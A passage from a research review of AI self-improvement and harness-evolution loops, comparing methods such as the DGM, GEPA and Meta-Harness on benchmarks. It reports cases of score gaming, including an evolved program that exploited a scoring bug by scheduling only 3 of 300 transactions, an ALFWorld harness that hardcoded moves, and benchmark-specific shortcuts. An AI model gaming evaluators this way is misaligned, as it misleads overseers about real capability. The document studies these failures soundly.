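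| DGM | Polyglot, 50 search tasks in several programming languages | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| DGM | Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2 | 30.7 |

The DGM's gain on Polyglot was smaller on the full benchmark than on the tasks that guided the search, but its score still more than doubled.

### Does a better agent make better improvements?

Gains can compound only if an improved agent is also better at producing further improvements. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes *structural recursion*, in which a revised agent controls a later round, from *effective recursion*, in which the revised agent also produces better successors on a comparable budget. The DGM is structurally recursive by design, and its researchers ran a control experiment relevant to whether it is also effectively recursive.

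In the control, the original agent made every edit, much as ADAS's fixed meta-agent does. The best scores were 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full DGM. On SWE-bench, 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full DGM. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at modifying agents than the original was. But the original was deliberately simple, so beating it does not show that each generation improves on the one before.

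Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the DGM could not edit one part of its improvement procedure, a hand-written step that turned past results into an instruction about what to change next. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents, lets the agent edit this step too, and some agents added a memory and a way to track performance across generations.

The researchers then used improvers that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics to build agents that grade mathematical solutions. The improvers did well, and a further test showed that nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task-solving code that came with it. This is good evidence that a loop can produce a better improver. On Polyglot, however, the system's gains were only comparable to the DGM's, and the researchers do not consider self-accelerating improvement established.

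*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent no longer always builds on its best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

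The engineers' version of the agent wrote all 99 of those rewrites and stayed fixed throughout, so the run could not show compounding gains. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of becoming more frequent.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an *ignition test*. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it rewrite itself in three runs, while the engineers' version rewrote it in three others. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 with self-rewriting and 0.782 with the engineers' version. Self-rewriting got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 when the engineers' version wrote the changes, but the runs varied too much to show a real difference in speed. Either improver could still have a modest advantage, but the researchers judged a larger test too expensive.

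A high task score also doesn't reliably predict which agent will be the best improver. Zelikman and colleagues noted that an improver can get better at its tasks without getting better at rewriting itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, addresses this problem by judging an agent partly by its descendants. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment where agents train models and modify harnesses, stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results.

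Shi and colleagues compared several methods on the same 100 held-out SWE-bench tasks. In each column, one model both proposed the changes and solved the tasks.

| Method | What changes | GPT-5.6 Terra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Nothing | 39 | 41 |
| Basic agent with worked examples | Nothing | 55 | 47 |
| GEPA | Prompts | 51 | 62 |
| DGM | The agent's own code | 50 | 55 |
| Meta-Harness | Harness code | 55 | 63 |
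| PluginRSI | Separate harness components | 65 | 69 |

The DGM did not beat GEPA or Meta-Harness with either model, even though those two methods use a fixed improver. With GPT-5.6 Terra, putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked as well as Meta-Harness. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The results still fit the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which attributes a large share of current gains to better engineering rather than to recursion.

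Progress can also build up when a loop saves reusable parts, even if the improver stays the same. PluginRSI stores tools, memory methods and other mechanisms in a library. Shi and colleagues restarted from the original harness but kept the library from an earlier search. After two rounds, the new search solved 69% of the held-out tasks, compared with 65% without the library. The difference is only four tasks. If it holds up, the gain came from better starting material, since the same fixed model wrote the edits in both cases.

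## Does the feedback do the work, or would more tries do as well?

Independent sampling uses no feedback, but it can still find good answers with enough attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing an excellent program, the chance of getting at least one is 39% after 100 attempts and 95% after 600. A fair comparison therefore gives independent sampling and the feedback-based method the same budget, and the result depends partly on what researchers count as the budget.

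### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Most comparisons give both sides the same number of candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) that this favors the loop, because each of its candidates uses more tokens. They analyzed logs of 600 runs in which GPT-5 mini improved programs for five tasks. Three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) each had 40 runs of 200 rounds per task. For comparison, the model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

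A candidate from a loop used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, one candidate from a loop used about as many tokens as six independent samples. The loop's prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. Retries and extra model calls add to the total.

The table shows the loop's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three methods and excludes programs that the researchers removed for exploiting errors in the scoring.

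| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem: place points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast: send data to many places at low cost | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Pack circles into a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Order transactions so that they finish sooner | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM: schedule work on language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

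At equal tokens, the loops beat sampling by 23% to 28% on the Heilbronn problem. In the other 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method, they led by 5% or less, except in one where sampling was slightly ahead. Matching tokens instead of the number of candidates lowered the average ratio of the loops' results to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07. Most of the leads were already small when the loops and sampling had the same number of candidates.

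Removing the exploits made a much bigger difference. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best scheduling program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scoring program didn't check for the missing ones. When Oved and colleagues required a complete schedule, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used this exploit, because the loop kept building on whatever scored highest.

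A lead of a few percent can matter. On circle packing, two of the three methods beat independent sampling by 4%, while AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles beat the previous record by less than 0.1%. Independent sampling therefore came close to the best known packings, but not close enough to compete for records.

The comparison also favors sampling in one respect, because it stops when the 8,000 samples run out, after about a fifth of the tokens that the loops used in total. At that point, doubling the number of samples improved the best score by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on Cloudcast, while the loops were still improving. The researchers therefore regard the loops' measured leads as lower bounds.

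The size of the lead also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two geometry tasks, with leads of 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1% to 7% on circle packing. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the loops led by 6% to 59% on the other three tasks. On Cloudcast, all three methods led by more than 50%, compared with at most 5% for GPT-5 mini. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of the methods can also change with the number of runs.

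### Simple baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models throughout. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine.

A second baseline did so on six. It has the model write a batch of programs, shows it a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and requests another batch. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve in eight of ten programming contests, where each method could write 50 programs.

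The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, so the individual results are uncertain. On the problem of arranging spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for data-science competitions, on only two of ten competitions, while the second baseline did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues mention that written feedback was important in this setting.

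How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. For example, ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching under the old statement had.

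### When the answer is only in the feedback

In 1,750 runs on nine tasks, Yang and Shi found that feedback had a much larger effect than these results suggest. Most loops both show the proposer feedback and have it build on the best candidate so far (parent inheritance). Their experiments separate the two. Some runs had both. In others, the proposer went back to the starting version every round but still saw feedback on that version's errors. Both kinds of run allowed at most 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for programs.

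Across seven main tasks and four ways of presenting feedback, parent inheritance raised held-out accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4.1 mini when the proposer saw up to four errors per round.

| Task | No feedback | Feedback, always editing the original | Feedback, editing the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label strings with exact category names | 27.9 | 40.8 | 91.7 |
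| Send support requests to the right queue | 0.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Answer customers under a company's policies | 5.6 | 29.4 | 98.1 |
| Write code that reads durations | 63.3 | 56.2 | 96.3 |
| Write code that reads file sizes | 73.8 | 76.7 | 92.9 |
| Reason about sentences with negation | 89.7 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| Convert dates | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The starting versions of the first five tasks leave out information the proposer needs, such as the queue names or the company's refund rules. The last two tasks require little information that the model lacks, so feedback and inheritance could add little.

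Feedback without inheritance even lowered accuracy on durations. The feedback included only a few failed formats, so the proposer wrote code for those and left out others it would have covered without feedback.

With inheritance, the best candidate keeps the rules found so far. Cases it now handles correctly leave the list of errors, and the proposer sees new ones. On the first five tasks, the proposer saw 46% to 86% of the search set in runs with inheritance. It saw at most 25% in runs that always went back to the original, because those runs showed it the same four errors every round. The experiments do not separate the benefit of keeping earlier text from the benefit of seeing new errors.

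In the banking test described earlier, the extra sentence telling the proposer to copy facts into the prompt raised accuracy to 85.6%, but only when the loop also had parent inheritance. With both, the best prompts contained an average of 11.7 of the 12 category names. With the sentence but no inheritance, every run ended with the four category names from its first four errors, and accuracy was 31.7%.

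Showing the proposer more errors at once did not make up for starting from the original each time. When the proposer always edited the original, a summary of every type of failure, with the correct answers, gave an average accuracy of 78.9% over the seven tasks. Showing it four errors at a time with inheritance gave 94.6%. Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer did not help on the three tasks where Yang and Shi tried it.

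Yang and Shi built most of the main tasks by leaving rules out of the starting version, which favors methods that collect rules over several rounds. The average gain from inheritance was smaller on their two public tasks, at 8.8 points. It was 15.8 points on the banking test but only 1.7 on the translation test, where the starting prompt wasn't missing any labels.

Extra tokens do not explain the gains, since inheritance used no more tokens on four of the seven main tasks. Token use is also distributed differently in prompt optimization than in Oved and colleagues' comparison. Yang and Shi found that GEPA used only 2% to 15% of its tokens to write new prompts. The rest went to testing prompts on minibatches and on the full selection set.

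Independent samples need those tests too. If writing takes 10% of a loop's tokens and an independent sample takes one-sixth as many tokens to write, the same number of tokens produces only about 9% more samples. The sixfold advantage for sampling therefore applies to programs that an ordinary computer can test, but not to prompts that a model has to test.

### Why both results can be true

More tries help only if the model has a realistic chance of producing the answer without feedback. Suppose a prompt needs 12 exact category names. If the model guesses each one correctly half the time, one prompt in 4,096 will contain all 12. If it guesses each one correctly a tenth of the time, only one in a trillion will, which is too few to find by sampling. If feedback reveals four names per round and the loop keeps them, it needs three rounds.

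The description of the circle packing problem states the whole problem, and the standard methods for solving it are in the model's training data. Many independent tries can therefore do nearly as well as the best feedback loop.

The Heilbronn problem also has no hidden information, yet the loops clearly did better. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of possible improvements, where editing a good program keeps making it better. Inheriting a better program can help on such problems even if the proposer learns no new facts, because further improvements are easier to reach from there.

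In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested this with small open models. One method always edited the original program, while Hill Sampling edited the best program so far. The editing prompt contained the task and the current program, but no past scores or criticism. With the same number of edits, Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and on the Erdős problem whose bound AlphaEvolve had lowered slightly. Its best circle packing, found after 14 rounds of 512 edits, was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's.

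Hill Sampling had no advantage on a third problem, which was to find a set of whole numbers with many more distinct differences than sums. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and can extend into the millions. Repeated edits did not correct this bad assumption, and every method got stuck at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A separate run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about sparse sets reached 99%.

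Hidden information also occurs in practical work. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) improved an agent that answers questions about payment records. The rules for calculating fees were spread across documents and data. Their proposer, a coding agent, could search the whole history of attempts and run its own database queries before it submitted a change.

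In one round, the proposer read an old trace and inferred that all matching fees should be added together. It checked this against a merchant's known total, and correct answers on the 300 questions used in the search rose from 28 to 95. On hard held-out questions, the final agent got 92.8% right, compared with 78.4% for Meta-Harness, 30.4% for GEPA and 8.0% for the starting agent.

The result comes mainly from Snowflake, the company that sells the coding agent, and the main comparison has no control that samples attempts independently. Still, the example suggests that GEPA did so much worse here because the list of failed answers did not contain the fee rules and GEPA's proposer could not run queries to find them.

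### Numbers, examples or written criticism?

A score determines which earlier candidates the proposer sees, and it can also appear as a number beside each one. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested these two effects separately in an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. On five programming tasks, hiding the numbers but still showing the best programs changed the final scores by less than 3%, and on one task the score rose slightly. Showing randomly chosen programs with their numbers lowered the scores by 9% to 46%.

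The score thus helped mainly by selecting good examples. In OPRO, by contrast, hiding the scores made the proposals worse. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can judge a program partly by reading it, but can tell little about how well a short instruction will work from its wording.

Gideoni and colleagues' second baseline seems to contradict this result, because it also showed the model randomly chosen programs and did well. But it excluded programs that had failed to run, used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and wrote complete new programs in batches. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences matters.

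Jiang and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve beat independent sampling on all five tasks. With the OpenAI models, however, sampling used 20% to 62% as many tokens as AlphaEvolve, which is the kind of unequal comparison that Oved and colleagues warn about.

Written criticism can add information that neither the score nor the best examples contain. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge code for drawing charts. A single attempt scored 46.20 out of 100. Several rounds of revision raised this to 54.30 when the proposer received only scores, and to 59.85 when it also received the judge's written suggestions.

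The score alone therefore gave about 60% of the improvement, though some of that may come from making more attempts. The full process used about 17 times the resources of one attempt, and Zhao and colleagues do not compare it with 17 independent attempts. The remaining 5.55 points are better evidence that criticism helps. But the same kind of model judge wrote the suggestions and gave the final scores, so part of this gain may reflect closer agreement with the judge.

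The content of the criticism also matters. When Yang and Shi grouped errors into patterns, their first version of the summaries often left out the criteria for a correct customer reply. Accuracy on that task was 51.9% with parent inheritance, compared with 98.1% when the proposer read four raw errors. Requiring the summaries to include the expected answers raised accuracy to 86.9%.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) gives another example of what a list of scores can leave out. The experiment tuned 12 settings of a program that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. People with lower incomes outnumbered the others by about three to one, and one of the settings corrects for this imbalance. An agent that read detailed test results set it to between 3 and 4. A simplified OPRO, which was given only past settings and their scores, left it close to 1 in all three runs.

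The final scores were nearly identical, at 0.9314 and 0.9303 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and Li warns that three runs cannot reliably distinguish gaps below about 0.005. The settings are more informative, because they show that the simplified OPRO repeatedly missed a property of the data that the agent found.

### Do elaborate acceptance rules help?

A *greedy* loop accepts a candidate only if it improves on the current best. It can get stuck when every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a classical remedy, sometimes accepts a worse candidate. If the current score is M and the new one is M′, it accepts a drop with probability

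exp((M′ − M) / T).

The "temperature" T falls over time, so large drops in score become less likely to be accepted. In one of Li's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rules for classifying breast tumors, and the rule sets were compared on 114 patients. In the first round, a new set that got one more patient wrong had an 85% chance of being accepted. T then fell by 30% per round, which reduced the chance to 38% by the sixth.

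Annealing, which sometimes accepts worse rules, was no more accurate than greedy search. Greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy on the test patients after about three rounds, while annealing averaged 94.1% after about seven. On the census task, the two scored practically the same, but greedy search needed about 13 evaluations and annealing 28. Running three proposers in parallel, each told to explore a different strategy, took 33 evaluations and did no better.

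Li's explanation is that a language model proposes candidates from a narrow range of conventional solutions. If that range contains only one good region, the search has no other region to get stuck in. In a related test on image classification, two of three runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings. In every task, most of the improvement came in the first round, which suggests that the model's prior knowledge contributed more than the repeated feedback. Li could not tell whether that knowledge involved reasoning about the task or memory of settings that had worked elsewhere.

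The same narrowness can exclude good solutions. On the census task, CMA-ES, a conventional algorithm, found an unusual combination of settings that none of the agents proposed. That combination scored slightly higher than the greedy agent's average, but CMA-ES used 50 evaluations, and the agent's best run matched its score.

Beck and colleagues also found that simple acceptance was enough. On the Erdős problem, they tried adding an archive of top programs, deliberately diverse examples, separate populations and the code's output. None gave a significant advantage over editing the single best program.

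These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. In Lange and colleagues' tests, progress leveled off when the search always edited the best program, and GEPA gained twice as much when it chose parents from a Pareto front as when it always edited the best prompt. The difference may be partly due to how many edits are sampled in each round. Beck and colleagues usually drew 64 or 512 edits before choosing the next parent, so they explored many directions without an archive. A loop that tries one edit at a time may need an archive to do the same. A Pareto front is also useful only when each candidate has several scores, as GEPA's prompts do, whereas a circle packing has just one.

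## How much of the gain carries over to new tasks?

A harness search is usually judged by how much it raises the score on the search set. Part of that gain may come from quirks of the search tasks, and part from extra computation, since the new harness may call the model ten times per task instead of once. The rest may come from a better way of doing the work, which is the part most likely to help on other tasks.

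### Splitting the gain

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimate each part by comparing the original and evolved harnesses with two more versions.

The *compute-matched baseline* is the original harness, given about as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, the original attempts each task ten times, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the answers. If the evolved harness uses no extra computation, the baseline is the original harness unchanged.

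The *neutralized* version is the evolved harness with its shortcuts switched off and everything else unchanged. A shortcut here is anything that works only because of how the benchmark was built, such as a table of answers. An AI agent looks for shortcuts and sets up both versions, and a person reviews its choices.

If S is the score on the search set, the three parts are:

T = S(compute-matched) − S(original)

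O = S(evolved) − S(neutralized)

G = S(neutralized) − S(compute-matched)

T is the gain from extra computation, O is the gain from *overfitting*, which here means exploiting patterns specific to the benchmark, and G is the remainder. They add up to the total gain because the two middle scores cancel.

Suppose the original harness solves 40% of the search tasks with one model call per task, and the evolved harness solves 70% with five. Running the original five times and taking a majority vote raises its score to 46%. The evolved harness also contains a rule that picks option C whenever a question is long, and without that rule it scores 55%. Of the 30-point gain, 6 points come from extra computation (T), 15 come from overfitting (O), and 9 remain (G).

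Any shortcut that nobody notices stays in the neutralized version and counts toward G, so the estimate of O is a lower bound and G is an upper bound on real improvement.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of executor, benchmark and search method. The 11 executors ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.8. Most runs used Meta-Harness. The others used SkillOpt, which edits only a document of advice, or AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. The gain was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. In those 21, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. Together, the two made up more than half of the gain in 14 cases.

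These averages hide a sharp split between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice research mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | Many varied answers to one prompt | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

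Thirteen of the 21 cases come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, and overfitting averages only 3% across the other eight. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore give a very different figure from 54%.

### A harness that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, an agent reads an instruction for a task, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table, then moves through a simulated home by choosing text commands. The smallest Qwen model won none of the 50 search games with the original harness. Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote the harness, expanding it from 66 lines of code to 503, and the Qwen model won all 50 games with the new version.

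The new harness never calls the Qwen model, and ordinary code chooses every move. The code identifies the object and the destination by matching the instruction against fixed patterns. A table lists likely places for 47 kinds of object, and a set of recipes covers the rest, such as heating things in the microwave.

A held-out test would not have exposed this. The same code won 93.3% of 120 new games, including types of chore that were missing from the search set. It included steps for cooling objects, though no search game required them, which suggests that Opus 4.8 used prior knowledge of the benchmark. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the goal. The code is a good solution for winning ALFWorld games, but it is not evidence that a small model has become better at planning, and a change in the wording of the instructions could break it.

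LiveMath has a simpler flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this kind of option is the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that selects the option, SkillOpt made it the default choice in its written advice, and AHE added an instruction to the prompt. The pattern also holds in the held-out questions, where the smallest Qwen model correctly answered all 53 questions with such an option but only 22 of the other 71.

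On CREATE, which rewards large and varied sets of good answers, the searches mainly added model calls. One Meta-Harness run produced a harness that makes 20 calls per prompt. Giving the original harness the same amount of computation recovered 49% of the new harness's gain. With a larger Qwen model, the original harness beat the new one when both used the same amount of computation.

### Mixed results on SWE-bench

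The SWE-bench harnesses had more features that could be useful elsewhere. One evolved harness warned the model when a command had failed to change any file, so that it would not submit an edit that was never made. The same harness also included a shortcut, an instruction to trim any fix that added 12 or more lines, because successful fixes in the search set tended to be short. Switching off that rule removed 23% of the gain.

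The gains from two of the four Meta-Harness runs carried over to 50 new tasks. In the other two runs, the evolved harness did worse than the original on the new tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had found no shortcuts and no extra computation in either. The search-set gains in those two runs, 8.3 and 12.5 points, amount to only four and six tasks out of 48. Hu and Tang found that choosing the best of many candidates on so few tasks favors those that scored well by luck, and the method cannot separate luck from improvement within G.

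Across the three benchmarks other than ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases and negative in four. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. This raised average held-out performance by about eight points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench but by less than one on LiveMath, where the validation questions have the same flaw. It improved held-out performance in 10 of 16 cases and reduced it in six.

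### Other held-out tests

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average gain. They ran AHE on 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, chose a harness using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve, so there is little for a better harness to improve.

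Weak starting points leave more room for improvement. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave models deliberately simple harnesses to improve and withheld the test tasks from them. On questions about a collection of documents, the best combination of model and coding tool raised the score from 34% to about 76%, closing 63% of the gap to a perfect score. On Terminal-Bench, the best result raised the score from 24% to about 46%, closing 29% of the gap. These gains were on unseen tasks, but much of the improvement may have come from adding features that a well-built harness already has.

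A strong agent also has more to lose. Let p be the share of tasks it solves before the change, r the share of its failures that the new harness fixes, and q the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. The net change is

(1 − p)r − pq.

A new harness that fixes half of an agent's failures adds 40 points if the agent solved 20% of tasks before. Even breaking every earlier success would subtract only 20 points. If the agent already solved 73.2%, the same fix rate adds only 13.4 points, and breaking about 18% of its earlier successes would cancel that gain.

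Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *TransHarness*. They evolved harnesses on 100 software tasks and tested them on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from different code repositories. The executor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, began at 73.2%. Meta-Harness raised its score by 2.0 points on the 100 search tasks but lowered it by 4.1 on DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, the executor gained 12.7 points from tasks it had previously failed and lost 16.8 from tasks it had previously solved. Part of both the gain and the loss is ordinary variation, since an unchanged agent can also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

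Xia and colleagues' own method gained 13.0 points and lost 9.7. It adds advice only when a specific event occurs during a task. For example, after the agent's tests pass, the harness may prompt the agent to check whether those tests cover every requirement. Replacing such advice with a prescribed fix lowered the score to 65.5%, well below the original harness. The method's net gain of 3.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so it could be due to chance. But the method raised the score in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that the researchers tried, which makes chance less likely.

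Two other projects had similar results. *HarnessCompass* (2026) limits the search to general mechanisms. A harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%. Huang and colleagues moved their MemoHarness from the model used in the search to six others, and all six improved on Terminal-Bench, by 4 to 23 points. The test had only 18 tasks, so the smaller gains amount to less than one task. On six unrelated benchmarks, the harness from the Terminal-Bench search improved three scores by 3 to 6 points and left the others almost unchanged.

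### More frequent success or new tasks?

A gain on new tasks can still mean two different things. The harness may help the model succeed more often on tasks that it could already solve now and then, which researchers call *elicitation*. Or it may bring new tasks within reach, which they call *expansion*. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separate the two with *pass@k*, the expected share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If n recorded attempts at a task include c successes, the task's contribution is

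1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record include at least one success.

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 tries, so a harness that raises the rate to 60% adds 50 percentage points to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@64. But if the model had almost no chance of solving the task before, even a modest success rate under the new harness raises pass@64 a lot.

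Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. One of their tests was LawBench, in which a model names the charges in Chinese criminal cases. The table compares the results, in percent, of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

| Model and harness | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, original | 18.86 | 53 |
| 20B, optimized | 44.00 | 56 |
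| 120B, original | 27.95 | 60 |

With one attempt per case, the smaller model scored 16.05 points higher than the larger one when it used its new harness. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the smaller model was 4 points behind. Its gain over its original harness also shrank, from 25.14 points with one attempt to 3 with 64. Of the 53 cases it had solved at least once with the original harness, it still solved 49, and it solved seven new ones. Those 49 cases account for 21.02 points of the 25.14-point gain, so most of the gain came from eliciting ability the model already had.

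The comparison at 64 attempts may somewhat understate how well the new harness performs. Kim and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the attempts differed mainly in which examples the prompt contained. The original harness drew new examples for every attempt. More varied attempts are more likely to include at least one success, even if each is worse on average.

At 64 attempts, the same harness scored 6 to 11 points below the original harness on three other classification datasets. One reason, visible in its code, is that it uses a prompt that allows several labels at once when a task has at least 30 short labels. This suits criminal cases, which can involve several charges, but a dataset of bank queries accepted only one label. The model answered one query with the correct label plus an extra one, which made the answer wrong.

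On HotpotQA, the new harnesses helped Qwen3-8B beat the larger Qwen3-32B overall at one attempt, but the gain was more limited on hard questions. With the new harnesses, the smaller model solved 70.7% to 73.2% of these within 128 attempts, compared with 70.7% with its original harness and 78.0% for the larger model. These percentages are consistent with 29, 30 and 32 questions out of 41, so the differences are small. Still, none of the 40 harnesses from one search enabled the smaller model to match the larger one on hard questions at any number of attempts. A new search that gave hard questions more weight raised the smaller model's success rate at one attempt from 56.9% to 59.3% but left its rate within 128 attempts unchanged.

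### When the loop adds something new

These results support the idea that when a model works from a fixed text, such loops mostly draw out abilities it already has. This doesn't hold in general, because a harness can also change what information the model receives.

One HotpotQA question depended on George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the article about Litto in 128 attempts. The model answered that the text did not mention the producer. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found and reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. The model could evidently use the fact once the harness found it, but more attempts with the original harness would probably have kept failing.

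Optimized harnesses also helped GPT-OSS-120B solve some additional tasks on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated phone and web applications. Within 128 attempts, the model solved 82.5% of the hard tasks with its original harness and 88.9% to 92.1% with the optimized ones. It also reached 92.1% with the original harness and more reasoning, so extra reasoning could also help it solve the tasks it gained with the new harnesses.

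Tools can also extend ability. Lin and Xu (2025) prove this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, using a problem whose answer includes the output of a random function, a string of m zeros and ones. A model that can run the function gets the string directly, but one that can't has to guess, with a 1 in 2^m chance of being right. For m = 256, no realistic number of attempts would be enough. They add that, in practice, a few lines of code can check ten million numbers, while a model that wrote out each check in words would run out of space.

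This proof compares a model that has a tool with one that doesn't. Many harness searches start with an agent that can already run code, so in principle it could write the same tools during any attempt. Saved tools can still make a large difference when the number of steps is limited. Wang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could also save notes, and 77.5 when it could rewrite the whole harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

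The models wrote tools for jobs such as comparing two screens to see what changed. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. Each harness was specific to one game, so this test doesn't measure transfer. Wang and colleagues also didn't check whether many more attempts with the fixed harness would have solved the same games.

Research on training has found a similar contrast. Earlier studies of mathematical reasoning found that reinforcement learning raised success on a single attempt, but that the original model caught up when both had many attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai and Shao, 2026) found that, for agents that use tools over several steps, the trained agent's lead instead grew with the number of attempts.

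New ability can also come from the proposer. The ALFWorld harness took a system built around a very small model from no wins to a perfect score. All of that ability came from Opus 4.8, which had written knowledge of the game into the code, and none came from the small model. When the proposer is stronger than the executor, tests of the executor alone are therefore a poor predictor of what the optimized system can do.

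## What happens when the score is not the goal?

Ding and colleagues found shortcuts that worked because of quirks in particular benchmarks. A more basic problem is that an evaluator can leave out or misjudge part of what people want. A test suite checks only some of a program's requirements, and a model that grades essays may misread its instructions. Repeatedly searching for higher scores then tends to find candidates that the evaluator overrates, even if no model in the loop is trying to cheat.

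### How selection finds the evaluator's errors

A candidate's proxy score can be split into two parts:

proxy score = true quality + evaluator's error.

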